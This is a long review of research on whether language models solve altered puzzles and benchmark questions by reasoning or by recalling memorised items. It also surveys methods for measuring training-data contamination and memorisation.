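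In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) altered difficult puzzles to make them trivial. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and the proof requires finding a quantity that no meeting changes. The researchers changed 13 to 15, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all of them become maroon. They made 97 such "unpuzzles" and published results for ten models in July 2025, using people to grade the answers. Every model did better on the originals than on the trivial versions, by margins ranging from 13 points for o3 to 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

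*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a set of mostly children's arithmetic and reasoning problems in Chinese, each paired with an altered version. There are 158 text pairs and 57 pairs with images. In one original text problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. The researchers tested 23 text models in early 2025, five times on each problem, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Average accuracy was 52 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals.

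The table gives accuracy in percent for six models evaluated on more than one of these tests. The exact model version sometimes differs between tests.

| Model | Unpuzzles: original | Unpuzzles: trivial version | RoR-Bench text: original | RoR-Bench text: altered | Phantom Recall: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 72.9 | 21.3 | 29.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 69.8 | 22.3 | 46.3 |
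| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 86.1 | 29.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 86.5 | 22.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | – | – | 58.4 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | – | – | 59.7 |

From the bounds above, GPT-4o's consistency on the unpuzzles is at most 20%, while o3's is between 62% and 74%.

The drops in score on RoR-Bench are probably somewhat inflated, because Yan and colleagues chose original problems that leading models could already solve but did not choose the altered ones that way. Even a model that handled both kinds equally well would tend to score higher on the originals.

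### Other reasons for failing the altered version

A model may fail an altered puzzle for reasons other than having memorised the original. The alteration may have made the puzzle harder, the new wording may be unclear, or the model may have treated the change as a misprint.

The unpuzzles largely rule out difficulty as the reason a model fails the altered version, because that version needs much less reasoning than the original. If a model can prove that groups of 13, 15 and 17 chameleons can never all become one colour, it should be able to pair off two groups of 15.

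Unclear wording is a bigger problem for Phantom Recall. The expected answer to the riddle of the three rooms is the first room, apparently because the fire is in a fireplace. But the riddle describes that room as "full of fireplace of raging fires", and many people would also avoid it. The models' claim about dead lions is still good evidence of recall, but counting the item as a failure depends on a doubtful answer key. In another variant, three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely two of them are to collide head-on. The expected answer is zero, since all three go the same way. One model explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and gave the answer to the original puzzle, 3/4. That is a sensible way to read an odd sentence, and a person might read it the same way.

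Yan and colleagues tested whether models failed the altered problems because they took the changes for misprints. They added an instruction saying that the problems were correct and that the model should follow their literal meaning. This raised o1's score on the altered problems from 29.9% to 41.0% and GPT-4.5's from 26.6% to 37.2%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 22.7% to 26.3%. Some failures evidently came from models correcting a supposed mistake, but most failures remained, and the average gap between the original and altered problems shrank only from 52 points to 47.

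The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. Models sometimes became too literal, for example by questioning the definition of "fair" when asked whether a game was fair. It is hard to decide how literally a model should read a question, because ordinary users make mistakes and usually want it to answer the question they meant.

A model may also fail an altered question because it has learned to give a solution whether or not one exists. Of the 158 altered text problems in RoR-Bench, 32 have no solution. None of the nine models in the detailed comparison answered more than 14% of these correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 3% correctly. Almost every textbook problem has a solution, so a model could learn to give one every time without having stored any particular problem. That habit is closer to a shortcut than to memorisation. It explains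 only part of the low scores on altered problems, because without those 32 problems o1 would still score only about 34% and DeepSeek-R1 about 28%.

Adding another unsolvable problem and its answer to the prompt, along with the instruction to read literally, also helped. GPT-4.5's score on the unsolvable problems rose from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only to 11%. GPT-4.5 could therefore recognise many unsolvable problems but did not do so by default.

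### Looking at the wrong answers

A wrong answer is better evidence of recall when it repeats the solution to the original puzzle. Malek and colleagues counted how often a model's response to an unpuzzle reproduced the original solution almost exactly and was wrong as a result. o1 did this on 22 of the 97 unpuzzles, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40. Among the eight models whose reasoning the researchers could examine, such responses made up between 28% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 60% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) of a model's wrong answers.

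A model can also answer an altered question correctly by recalling the original. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 used the proof from the original puzzle, found that it no longer ruled out all the chameleons becoming the same colour, and answered "yes". The answer is correct, but the reasoning isn't, because failing to rule out an outcome doesn't show that it is possible. An automatic grader would have counted this as a success. GPT-4o gave only 19 correct answers in total, and 13 of them contained material that belonged to the original puzzle.

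To find out whether the familiar wording was causing the failures, the researchers rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in new settings. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. The numbers also changed, but the solution stayed the same. All nine models in this comparison did better on the rewritten versions than on the unpuzzles. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, o1's from 50% to 59% and o3's from 75% to 80%.

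This is strong evidence that resemblance to a famous puzzle does some harm, since the two versions need the same reasoning. But the resemblance doesn't explain most of the failures. o1 got half of the unpuzzles wrong and still got 41% of the rewritten ones wrong, although people are supposed to find the answers obvious. Perhaps a model can recognise the chameleon puzzle even when it is about football, so the rewriting removes only part of the effect of recall. Some of the problems may also be less obvious than intended.

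o3 is an exception to the general pattern. On these 64 problems it scored 73% on the original puzzles and 75% on the trivial versions, so it showed no drop at all. Its 13-point drop on the full set must come mainly from the other 33 puzzles, which include those that ask for a strategy instead of a number or a category.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed only the numbers in a very short problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers ran four versions with small numbers, each at least 30 times per model and prompt. They first published the problem in 2024 and continued the tests up to early 2025, adding reasoning models, which write out a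 long chain of working before they answer.

Among the ordinary language models, GPT-4o did best with an average of 59%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 51% and GPT-4 with 48%. Most others scored below 40%, and many never got it right. Although GPT-4 averaged 48%, it was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. The same method solves both, so the accuracy of a model that had worked out the family relationships should not depend so heavily on the numbers.

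The researchers then kept the first sentence and asked easier questions about it, such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer, M + 1. Models that failed the original problem mostly got these questions right, whatever the numbers. They could therefore read the sentence, tell that Alice is a girl and add one, but they failed to consider the family from the brother's point of view.

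These swings show poor semantic sensitivity, but they don't show that a model memorized anything. A model can also reach the right number by a wrong method. In the weaker models, the researchers found correct answers that rested on entirely wrong reasoning, and counted them as failures.

The researchers tested separately for memorisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the problem became public. It was right almost every time on the original and on a version about Bob, but did much worse on a similar, still unpublished problem with both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspected that the original had leaked into its training data. To see what a leak would do, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original, but it still did poorly on the problem with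 both children.

The experiment shows that training on the problem is enough to produce this pattern, but it doesn't show that this happened in Claude. One month leaves little time for a leak, and the problem with two named children may simply be harder.

Reasoning models did better on average. On a version about friends, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, but their scores still varied widely with the set of numbers used. A smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 94% on a competition mathematics benchmark and 0.3% on this problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across three of the newer versions, and their scores varied little.

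### Replacing the facts but keeping the template

A more systematic way to control difficulty is to change the names and numbers in a fixed template. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, September 2026) applies this to the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with twelve questions for each. Every passage has ten altered versions, in which invented people, places, dates and numbers replace the real ones. Rules keep each version coherent. For example, events must stay in the same order, and if the original says that 9 injured and 5 dead make 14 casualties, the new numbers must add up too.

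The nine models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several open models. The most informative questions require calculation or inference and have answers that change with the invented facts. On these, every model scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower with the invented passages than with the real ones. Familiar content evidently helps, even when the passage contains everything needed to answer the question.

Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to these questions matched the true answer from the original passage. Many more should have matched if the models had been ignoring the altered passage and recalling the real fact. The loss of accuracy therefore can't be used to count recalled answers.

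The low rate doesn't rule out recall on the real passages. A passage in which every name is invented contains little that would prompt a model to recall facts about, say, the Apollo programme. The measure also covers only wrong answers on invented passages, whereas recall would mostly help a model get the real ones right.

Passages that mix real and invented facts test this better. Accuracy fell as the share of invented names and numbers rose to about half, then partly recovered when all of them were invented. This pattern would be expected if stored knowledge interferes with reading, because a half-invented passage still contains familiar names, and what a model learned about them in training can conflict with the passage.

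A matched template keeps the solution steps the same, but the altered text may be harder to read, since invented names can be harder to keep track of than familiar ones. Six of the nine models also did significantly worse on questions that only required finding a changed fact stated in the passage, which suggests that part of the difference comes from reading rather than reasoning.

### Disguising a language

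In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) used human participants to estimate how much harder an alteration makes a problem. They started with 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives translated words or sentences from a language the student is unlikely to know, and the student works out the language's rules to translate something new. A model that already knows the language, such as Welsh, can answer without working out the rules.

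The researchers disguised each language by consistently swapping its letters, or groups of letters that represent one sound. The swaps had to preserve the rules the student needs to discover. In Turkish, for instance, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz*, *-suz*, *-süz* or *-sız*, depending on the last vowel of the word. Each form goes with a pair of vowels, such as *e* and *i* for *-siz*, and a swap that broke up the pairs would make the rule much harder to find. Experts therefore wrote separate swapping rules for each problem and produced up to six disguised versions of it.

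The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems. The highest score on the disguised versions was 0.48, by GPT-5. Scores tended to drop more for widely spoken languages, for example by 0.59 on a Japanese problem and 0.57 on an Italian one.

Stored answers are unlikely to be the main reason models did worse on the disguised problems. The researchers obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online, and scores fell by a similar amount when these were disguised. Knowledge of the language is a better explanation. GPT-4o could translate an English sentence about a doctor going to Wales into Welsh even when the researchers removed the examples needed to work out the rules. The translation is therefore no evidence that the model can work out unfamiliar rules, which is what the problem is meant to test, though it may have understood the sentence.

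172 people were each given either the original or a disguised version of one of six easier problems, and they scored 5.7 points lower on the disguised versions. On the same six problems, the models scored 8.6 points lower, but the reasoning models only 5.8. The reasoning models' drop was about the same as people's, so the added difficulty of the disguised versions could explain all of it. Six easy problems are too few to show whether this also holds for harder ones, but the human results are a reason not to attribute the models' entire drop to prior knowledge.

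### "None of the other answers"

In multiple-choice tests, a researcher can remove the correct option and leave the question unchanged. In 2025, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco replaced each correct option with "none of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A model that has memorized the original answer, or merely associates its words with the question, can no longer select that answer.

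Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, and by 50% on a private set of university entrance questions. The private questions were much less likely to be in any model's training data, so the similar fall suggests that most of the drop doesn't come from having seen the test. The altered questions are also harder. On an ordinary question, a model can choose the most plausible option without being sure about the others, but to choose "none of the above" it has to reject all the others. Some models may also have learned to avoid that option, which is often wrong in real exams.

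### GSM-Symbolic and its rerun

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in October 2024. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. The paper tested 25 models and found that accuracy varied between versions of the same question and fell when the numbers changed. According to *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, a commentary on the paper, each template produced 50 questions, and all but one of the open models tested had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

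Adding a statement that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer preserves the question's meaning, yet it caused the largest drops in accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and some models fell by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and do not reason.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The original researchers had not released their questions with irrelevant statements, so the new team had Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant statement for each of 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. With all of these included, the fall in accuracy was almost the same as in 2024.

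The team then checked whether the additions were irrelevant. In one, three of a basketball player's shots "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". The answer key treated this as irrelevant, but it plausibly changes the player's total. Another gave an item's price last month alongside its current price. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 additions as truly irrelevant, including a discount for buying at least 50 of an item when the question involved fewer. Accuracy on those 117 questions fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

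The team concluded that the claims of 2024 no longer describe leading models. But the rerun used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was current when the original paper came out, and it also passed once the ambiguous additions were removed. Improvements in models since then can't explain that result. Many of the 2024 failures may have been reasonable readings of unclear questions, although nobody can check this without the original items.

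The audit used a language model to judge whether statements were relevant, which is the ability being tested, so it may have kept the additions that are easiest for language models to dismiss. A second audit by Opus 4.6 kept 36% of the items instead of 12%, and the two often disagreed, but the falls were close to zero in both. With 117 questions, the test could also miss a fall of a few points.

Models from early 2026 clearly pass this test. They can solve school mathematics problems with new names and numbers, and ignore plainly irrelevant additions. The low scores on altered puzzles come from models of 2024 and the first half of 2025, which are several generations old, so those scores shouldn't be used to describe current models. Even in that period, o3 had already closed the gap on part of the unpuzzle set.

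Familiarity still made a measurable difference in Tighidet and colleagues' tests in September 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of all questions correctly when the passages were real and 92.3% when they were invented, so its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. More reasoning doesn't necessarily remove such a gap. The open model GPT-OSS-20B had a gap of 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 points at high effort.

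## Measuring memorisation and the effect of seeing the test

Tests with altered puzzles look for memorisation from the outside, because outsiders rarely know what a commercial model trained on. Researchers who know a model's training data, or choose it themselves, can test for memorisation more directly. But "the model has seen the test" can mean four different things:

- The item was available online.
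- The item was in the training data.
- The model can reproduce the item.
- Having the item in the training data changed the model's answer.

Contamination inflates a benchmark score only if the last claim is true, and none of the others implies it.

### Exposure without an effect

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained its answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. Someone collecting training data could therefore have picked up those questions, but the search can't show that any particular developer did.

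The paper also puts the resulting gain in MMLU scores at 4 percentage points. That figure is the product of the reported accuracy, the share of contaminated questions and a fixed factor:

0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04.

The formula would give the same 4 points if exposure had no effect on any answer.

A model trained on test questions may later answer them no better than it did before. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four copies of every question from four benchmarks. Its accuracy on them rose by an average of 17 percentage points. The researchers then completed 13% of the remaining training, using ordinary text, and 87% of the gain disappeared. On two of the four benchmarks, the model was no longer measurably better than before it was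 trained on the questions.

A model can also reproduce text it never trained on. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes models that exactly completed passages removed from their training data. One passage listed the days from Friday, December 19 onward, which anyone who knows the calendar can continue. *Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives counting from 1 to 1,000 as a similar case.

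A model that can recite a question and its answer may also be able to work the answer out, which is another case of overdetermination.

### Comparing models trained with and without an item

Counterfactual memorisation measures the difference that one item makes. For an item x, it is

mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x).

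Performance can be any score, such as the share of the item's tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model predicts correctly. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) estimated it by training 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. About 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not, so the same 400 models gave a score for every document.

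In a smaller example, two of eight models were trained on a report of a minor local event. Those two predict 88% and 84% of its tokens correctly, an average of 86%. The other six get 30%, 34%, 28%, 36%, 32% and 32%, an average of 32%. The report's score is 0.86 − 0.32 = 0.54. The table compares this case with two other invented ones.

| Text | Models trained with it | Models trained without it | Counterfactual memorisation |
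|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a minor local event | 86% | 32% | 0.54 |
| A document made up of stock phrases | 97% | 96% | 0.01 |
| Garbled characters | 9% | 7% | 0.02 |

Stock phrases score close to zero, even though every model can reproduce them, because the models trained without this document trained on the same phrases elsewhere. Suppose a text has ten other copies in the collection, and each model trains on a random quarter of the collection. A model trained without one copy has only a 0.75^10 ≈ 6% chance of training without the other ten, so about 94% of the "without" group did train on the text.

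Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in news articles. A report on new stock options, one of many that differed only in company names and numbers, scored 0.036, while an article in capital letters about job discrimination against Jews scored 0.65. Among articles with at least one near-duplicate, the score had a correlation of −0.39 with the number of near-duplicates. Ghosh and colleagues also found that the choice of measure can reverse the order in which a model appears to memorise strings. In one of their experiments, the model appeared to memorise the most frequent of three strings first when they measured recall, but last when they measured counterfactual memorisation.

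If fifty websites carry a test question, removing one copy from the training data may not change the model's answer, even if removing all fifty would. A low score from removing one copy therefore doesn't rule out contamination. To find out whether a benchmark score depends on contamination, a researcher has to remove the question together with its close variants.

A high score can also be misleading, because it depends on how well the comparison models perform. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 60 passes over the same data, and accuracy on unseen text began to fall after about the fifth. Part of the final gap may come from the models getting worse at text they hadn't seen. Ghosh and colleagues propose using the comparison models' best performance at any point in training. In the example above, if those models had peaked at 40% before falling to 32%, the score would be 0.46 instead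 of 0.54.

### How likely is the same text without training on it?

Training hundreds of versions of a leading model is too expensive, but researchers can instead test an existing model on text it trained on and similar text it cannot have seen. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the data ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it reproduced the continuation exactly.

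| Length of the ending | Reproduced, seen text | Baseline from unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the baseline rate for unseen text is about 24% of the 7.54% rate for seen text. A researcher who tested only the seen passages would have attributed every match to memorisation, although the model can produce many short endings because they are predictable. The comparison doesn't show which of the reproduced endings were predictable. At 50 tokens, exact matches are much rarer but are far stronger evidence of memorisation. Only one supposedly unseen passage produced a match, and it turned out to have been in the training data.

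The same idea works with probabilities. Given N unseen texts, the researchers calculate for each suspected text

p = (1 + number of unseen texts that the model finds at least as likely) / (N + 1).

If 4 of 999 unseen texts are at least as likely as the suspected one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A researcher who claims memorisation only when p is at most 0.01 will wrongly flag no more than 1% of unseen texts on average. The rule also works when the prompt reveals the text. A model asked to repeat a sentence repeats seen and unseen sentences equally well, so none counts as memorised.

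Cooper and colleagues also compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. They found evidence of memorisation for 68.5% of the text of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost none for *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Much of the rest was far more probable than comparable unseen text but still extremely improbable. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts to produce. They therefore use the term "extractable memorisation" only for text that passes the comparison and that someone could realistically get the model to produce.

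These results depend on how well the unseen text matches the seen text. Wikipedia entries from 2024 may cover newer people and events. If so, their wording would be harder to predict, and memorisation would look more common than it is. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching can only be a best effort.

### Remembering the logic but not the wording

A search for exact wording misses any memorised content that a model expresses differently. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for such cases in computer code, where running two programs shows whether they do the same thing. They gave each model the opening line of a function from its training data, along with the code before it, and had the model write the rest. An AI agent then ran the original and the new version on about ten different inputs. They called a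 function functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

- The two versions behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Their texts had little overlap.
- A comparison model that had not gone through the same later stage of training did not write an equivalent function.

In one example, the original function contained specific values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B wrote a differently structured function whose output matched the original's on 80% of the inputs, while the comparison model's version matched on none. Across four open models and five programming languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. The researchers had selected functions with distinctive logic, so these aren't rates for code in general. Comparing wording alone would have missed 92.2% of the functions that execution flagged.

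Some of these cases may not be memorisation. The comparison models were mostly earlier versions of the same models, which had missed a whole stage of training and not just the functions in question. The later versions may have become better at programming, though that is a less convincing explanation for arbitrary values such as those for the cities.

OLMo-3-32B reproduced the logic of some Python functions but not their exact code. These functions had an average of 83 near-equivalents in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. The model may have learned a common pattern from many variants without storing any one function.

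A model that has memorised what a solution does, independently of how the solution is worded, can pass a reworded test from memory, just as it passed the original.

### Adding test items to the training data

The most direct way to measure contamination is to cause it. A researcher puts some test items in the training data, holds others back, and compares the scores. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) uses a second model with the same training but no added items. The effect is

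(exposed − held-back accuracy, contaminated model) − (exposed − held-back accuracy, clean model).

If the contaminated model scores 80% on the exposed items and 70% on the others, the gap is 10 points. If the clean model scores 66% and 64% on the same two groups, 2 of those points come from the items themselves, so the effect of contamination is 8 points.

Bordt and colleagues trained models of several sizes on multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks, varying the number of copies of the questions. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so larger models had more training text. The table shows accuracy in percent for three model sizes.

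| Parameters | Held-back questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42 | 48 | 57 | 96 |
| 774 million | 49 | 65 | 81 | 96 |
| 1.6 billion | 52 | 68 | 82 | 95 |

Four copies raised the largest model's accuracy by about 16 points. But developers now commonly train models on much more text relative to their size. When Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on 15 times as much text as the 20-token rule suggests, 12 copies had no detectable effect. In another run, they added the copies only near the beginning, and enough later training on new text removed even the effect of 144 copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) largely replicates this result, though a small difference remained at 144 copies, which the researchers suspect came from differences between the groups of questions.

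*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and randomly assigned test items to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The effect grew more slowly with the number of copies in models trained on 500 billion tokens. It also depended on timing, since a model given the items only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end.

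The most useful result for separating memory from meaning comes from WinoGrande, a benchmark that includes minimal pairs. In a typical pair, one question would ask what was too large when a trophy didn't fit in a suitcase, and the other would ask what was too small. After training on one member of a pair, models did worse on the other member than on pairs they had never seen. They also did worse on items they had trained on when the format changed, for example from filling in a blank to multiple choice, than on unseen items in the new format.

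### When the model has to write a full solution

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The set has 5,000 competition mathematics problems, and the models had to write complete solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of models that had not seen the test set. Scores jumped at around 100 copies, and some heavily contaminated models solved nearly every problem.

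For the largest model, 100 copies came to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of all its training text, which is far more than a few copies on the web would add. Even one copy made the correct solutions more probable, so contamination measurably affected the model at far fewer copies than it took to change the score.

Memorising a full solution probably takes more copies than memorising a multiple-choice answer, because the model has to reproduce a long text without an error. If it has a 99% chance of producing each token correctly, it completes 100 tokens without an error about 37% of the time, but 400 tokens only about 2% of the time. Raising the sampling temperature makes a model choose less likely words more often, so it should make these errors more likely. In the most contaminated models, raising it from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 in models with few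 or no copies.

The gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. With up to 316 copies, no model solved more than 0.04% of the changed problems. This is clear evidence that the models had memorised the solutions, but weaker evidence on whether memorised answers survive rewording in general, because these models were too small to solve such problems without relying on the familiar text.

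In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) tested larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, on newly created tasks. Each task showed a made-up key and four possible values, and the model had to choose the value that a private list assigned to that key. A program then inserted the chosen value into a database query or a piece of Python code and checked the output. Nobody could work out the right value from the question, so a model that had not seen the list had a 25% chance of guessing right.

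Singh fine-tuned two versions of each model for each kind of task. One version trained on half the keys and the other on the rest, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed version of the same model. The correct value appeared in two formats, 32 times each. Without exposure, accuracy was about 25% throughout. The table shows how many percentage points exposure added.

| Model and task | Original wording | Reworded | Names in the data or code changed |
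|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

If a model recalls a share r of the answers and guesses the rest, exposure adds 0.75r to its accuracy. The largest gain, 10.7 points, therefore corresponds to recalling about 14% of the answers. Singh's settings, including how strongly the fine-tuning affected the output, differed between models and tasks, so the table can't show which model is more prone to memorisation. Singh also fine-tuned the models directly on the answers, which differs from including a few copies of them among trillions of words of training data.

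The gains survived rewording, unlike those in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment. But the reworded tasks kept the same made-up keys, which the model needs to look up the stored values. *LeakScale* shows that a model can still recall an answer when the surrounding text changes, as long as the relevant cue remains. A paraphrased exam question might also keep such a cue, for example an unusual name or combination of facts.

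### Do reworded benchmarks change the rankings?

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared original and reworded items from four benchmarks. They first checked the method on versions of Llama 2 7B whose contamination was known. For each one, they calculated

(original − reworded accuracy, tested model) − (original − reworded accuracy, clean model).

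Without subtracting the clean model's gap, the test would have wrongly identified clean models as having memorised HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most sensible ending to a passage. Clean models scored about 21 points lower on its reworded items because those items were harder.

With the correction, average inflation was 18.7 points for models trained on the test items and −1.2 points for two models trained only on the benchmarks' legitimate training data. The method failed to detect contamination in models trained on the reworded test items, giving −9.1 points, but comparing the reworded items with entirely new ones revealed it.

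Xiao and Cheng then applied the method to 47 public models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. The models ranked almost the same on original and reworded items, with a correlation of 0.997, and none moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed a larger advantage on the original items than other models had, when compared with both reworded and new items. The clearest case was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, with an advantage of 16.4 points over reworded items.

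The title's claim that contamination inflates scores rests on the deliberately contaminated models. For the public models, Xiao and Cheng measured each gap against the median of all 47, so any inflation that most of them share cancels out. The results are good evidence that contamination did not help some of these models much more than others, but they can't show whether it raised every model's score by 10 points or by none. The method could also miss memorisation that carries over to new wording, such as the kind Meeus and colleagues found in code.

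### How a memorisation story can fit any result

Reddy and Karmakar also tested six models on about 100 MMLU questions in their original form, as paraphrases, and in an "indirect" version that described key people or things without naming them. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and the indirect versions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. They took this drop as evidence of memorisation. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models, in percent, and how Reddy and Karmakar interpreted it.

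| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 | Relies on familiar wording |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 | Copes well with changes in wording |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 | Has memorised the concepts but not the exact words |

A large fall in score counts as memorisation for Qwen, while a small one counts as robustness for GPT-4o and as a different kind of memorisation for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o's rise of 8.9 points on the paraphrases is unexplained, but one could also attribute it to memorisation by supposing that the original wording had triggered a wrong answer stored in training. If falls, rises and unchanged scores can all be signs of memorisation, we can't use the scores to test whether it happened.

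GPT-4o's result could have more ordinary explanations. The model wrote the paraphrases itself, and its rewording may have made the questions clearer or hinted at the answer it was already likely to choose. The rise could also be partly chance, since 8.9 points on about 100 questions is a net change of only about nine answers.

DeepSeek-R1's scores are close to the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions, which suggests a problem with the test. In a separate experiment, Reddy and Karmakar removed one word from each of 513 questions and asked the models to fill it in. The other five models restored the exact word in 50% to 62% of the questions, while DeepSeek-R1 never did. A capable model would surely guess a few missing words from context, even if it had never seen the questions. More likely, the program marking the answers couldn't read them properly, perhaps because the model's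 reasoning was mixed in with them or cut them off.

The successes of the other five are not clear evidence of memorisation either. Reddy and Karmakar compared their success rate with the chance of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary, about 0.002%. The sentence around a gap usually narrows the choice to a few words, so the proper baseline is how often the same models correctly fill gaps in questions they have never seen.

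The paper's evidence linking contamination to the fall in accuracy by subject is similarly loose. Accuracy on indirect questions fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper cites the web-search rate for accounting, another professional subject, as evidence that law is heavily contaminated. For ethics it cites philosophy, where the search flagged six of nine questions, although the humanities as a whole had the lowest rate of any category.

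This would have been a real test if it had included new questions of similar difficulty, unpublished until the models had finished training. If GPT-4o's rewording lowered accuracy by 7 points on both the old and the new questions, the rewording would explain the whole fall. A much larger fall on the old questions than on the new ones would be evidence that the models had memorised the old ones.

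## Familiar grammatical patterns with unfamiliar words

Replacing a contaminated benchmark requires new questions that test the same ability. Grammatical constructions can supply almost unlimited numbers of them, because a speaker who knows a pattern can fill it with words they have never heard there. "I yawned my way back to the Narrow Neck" is an unusual sentence, but English speakers understand that the writer travelled while yawning. "Yawn" is not a verb of motion, so the idea of travel comes mainly from the pattern "[verb] one's way [somewhere]". If "yawn" rarely appears in this pattern in a model's training data, memorized sentences will be little help in interpreting it. The model may still use "back to" as a cue for travel, so these tests also need controls.

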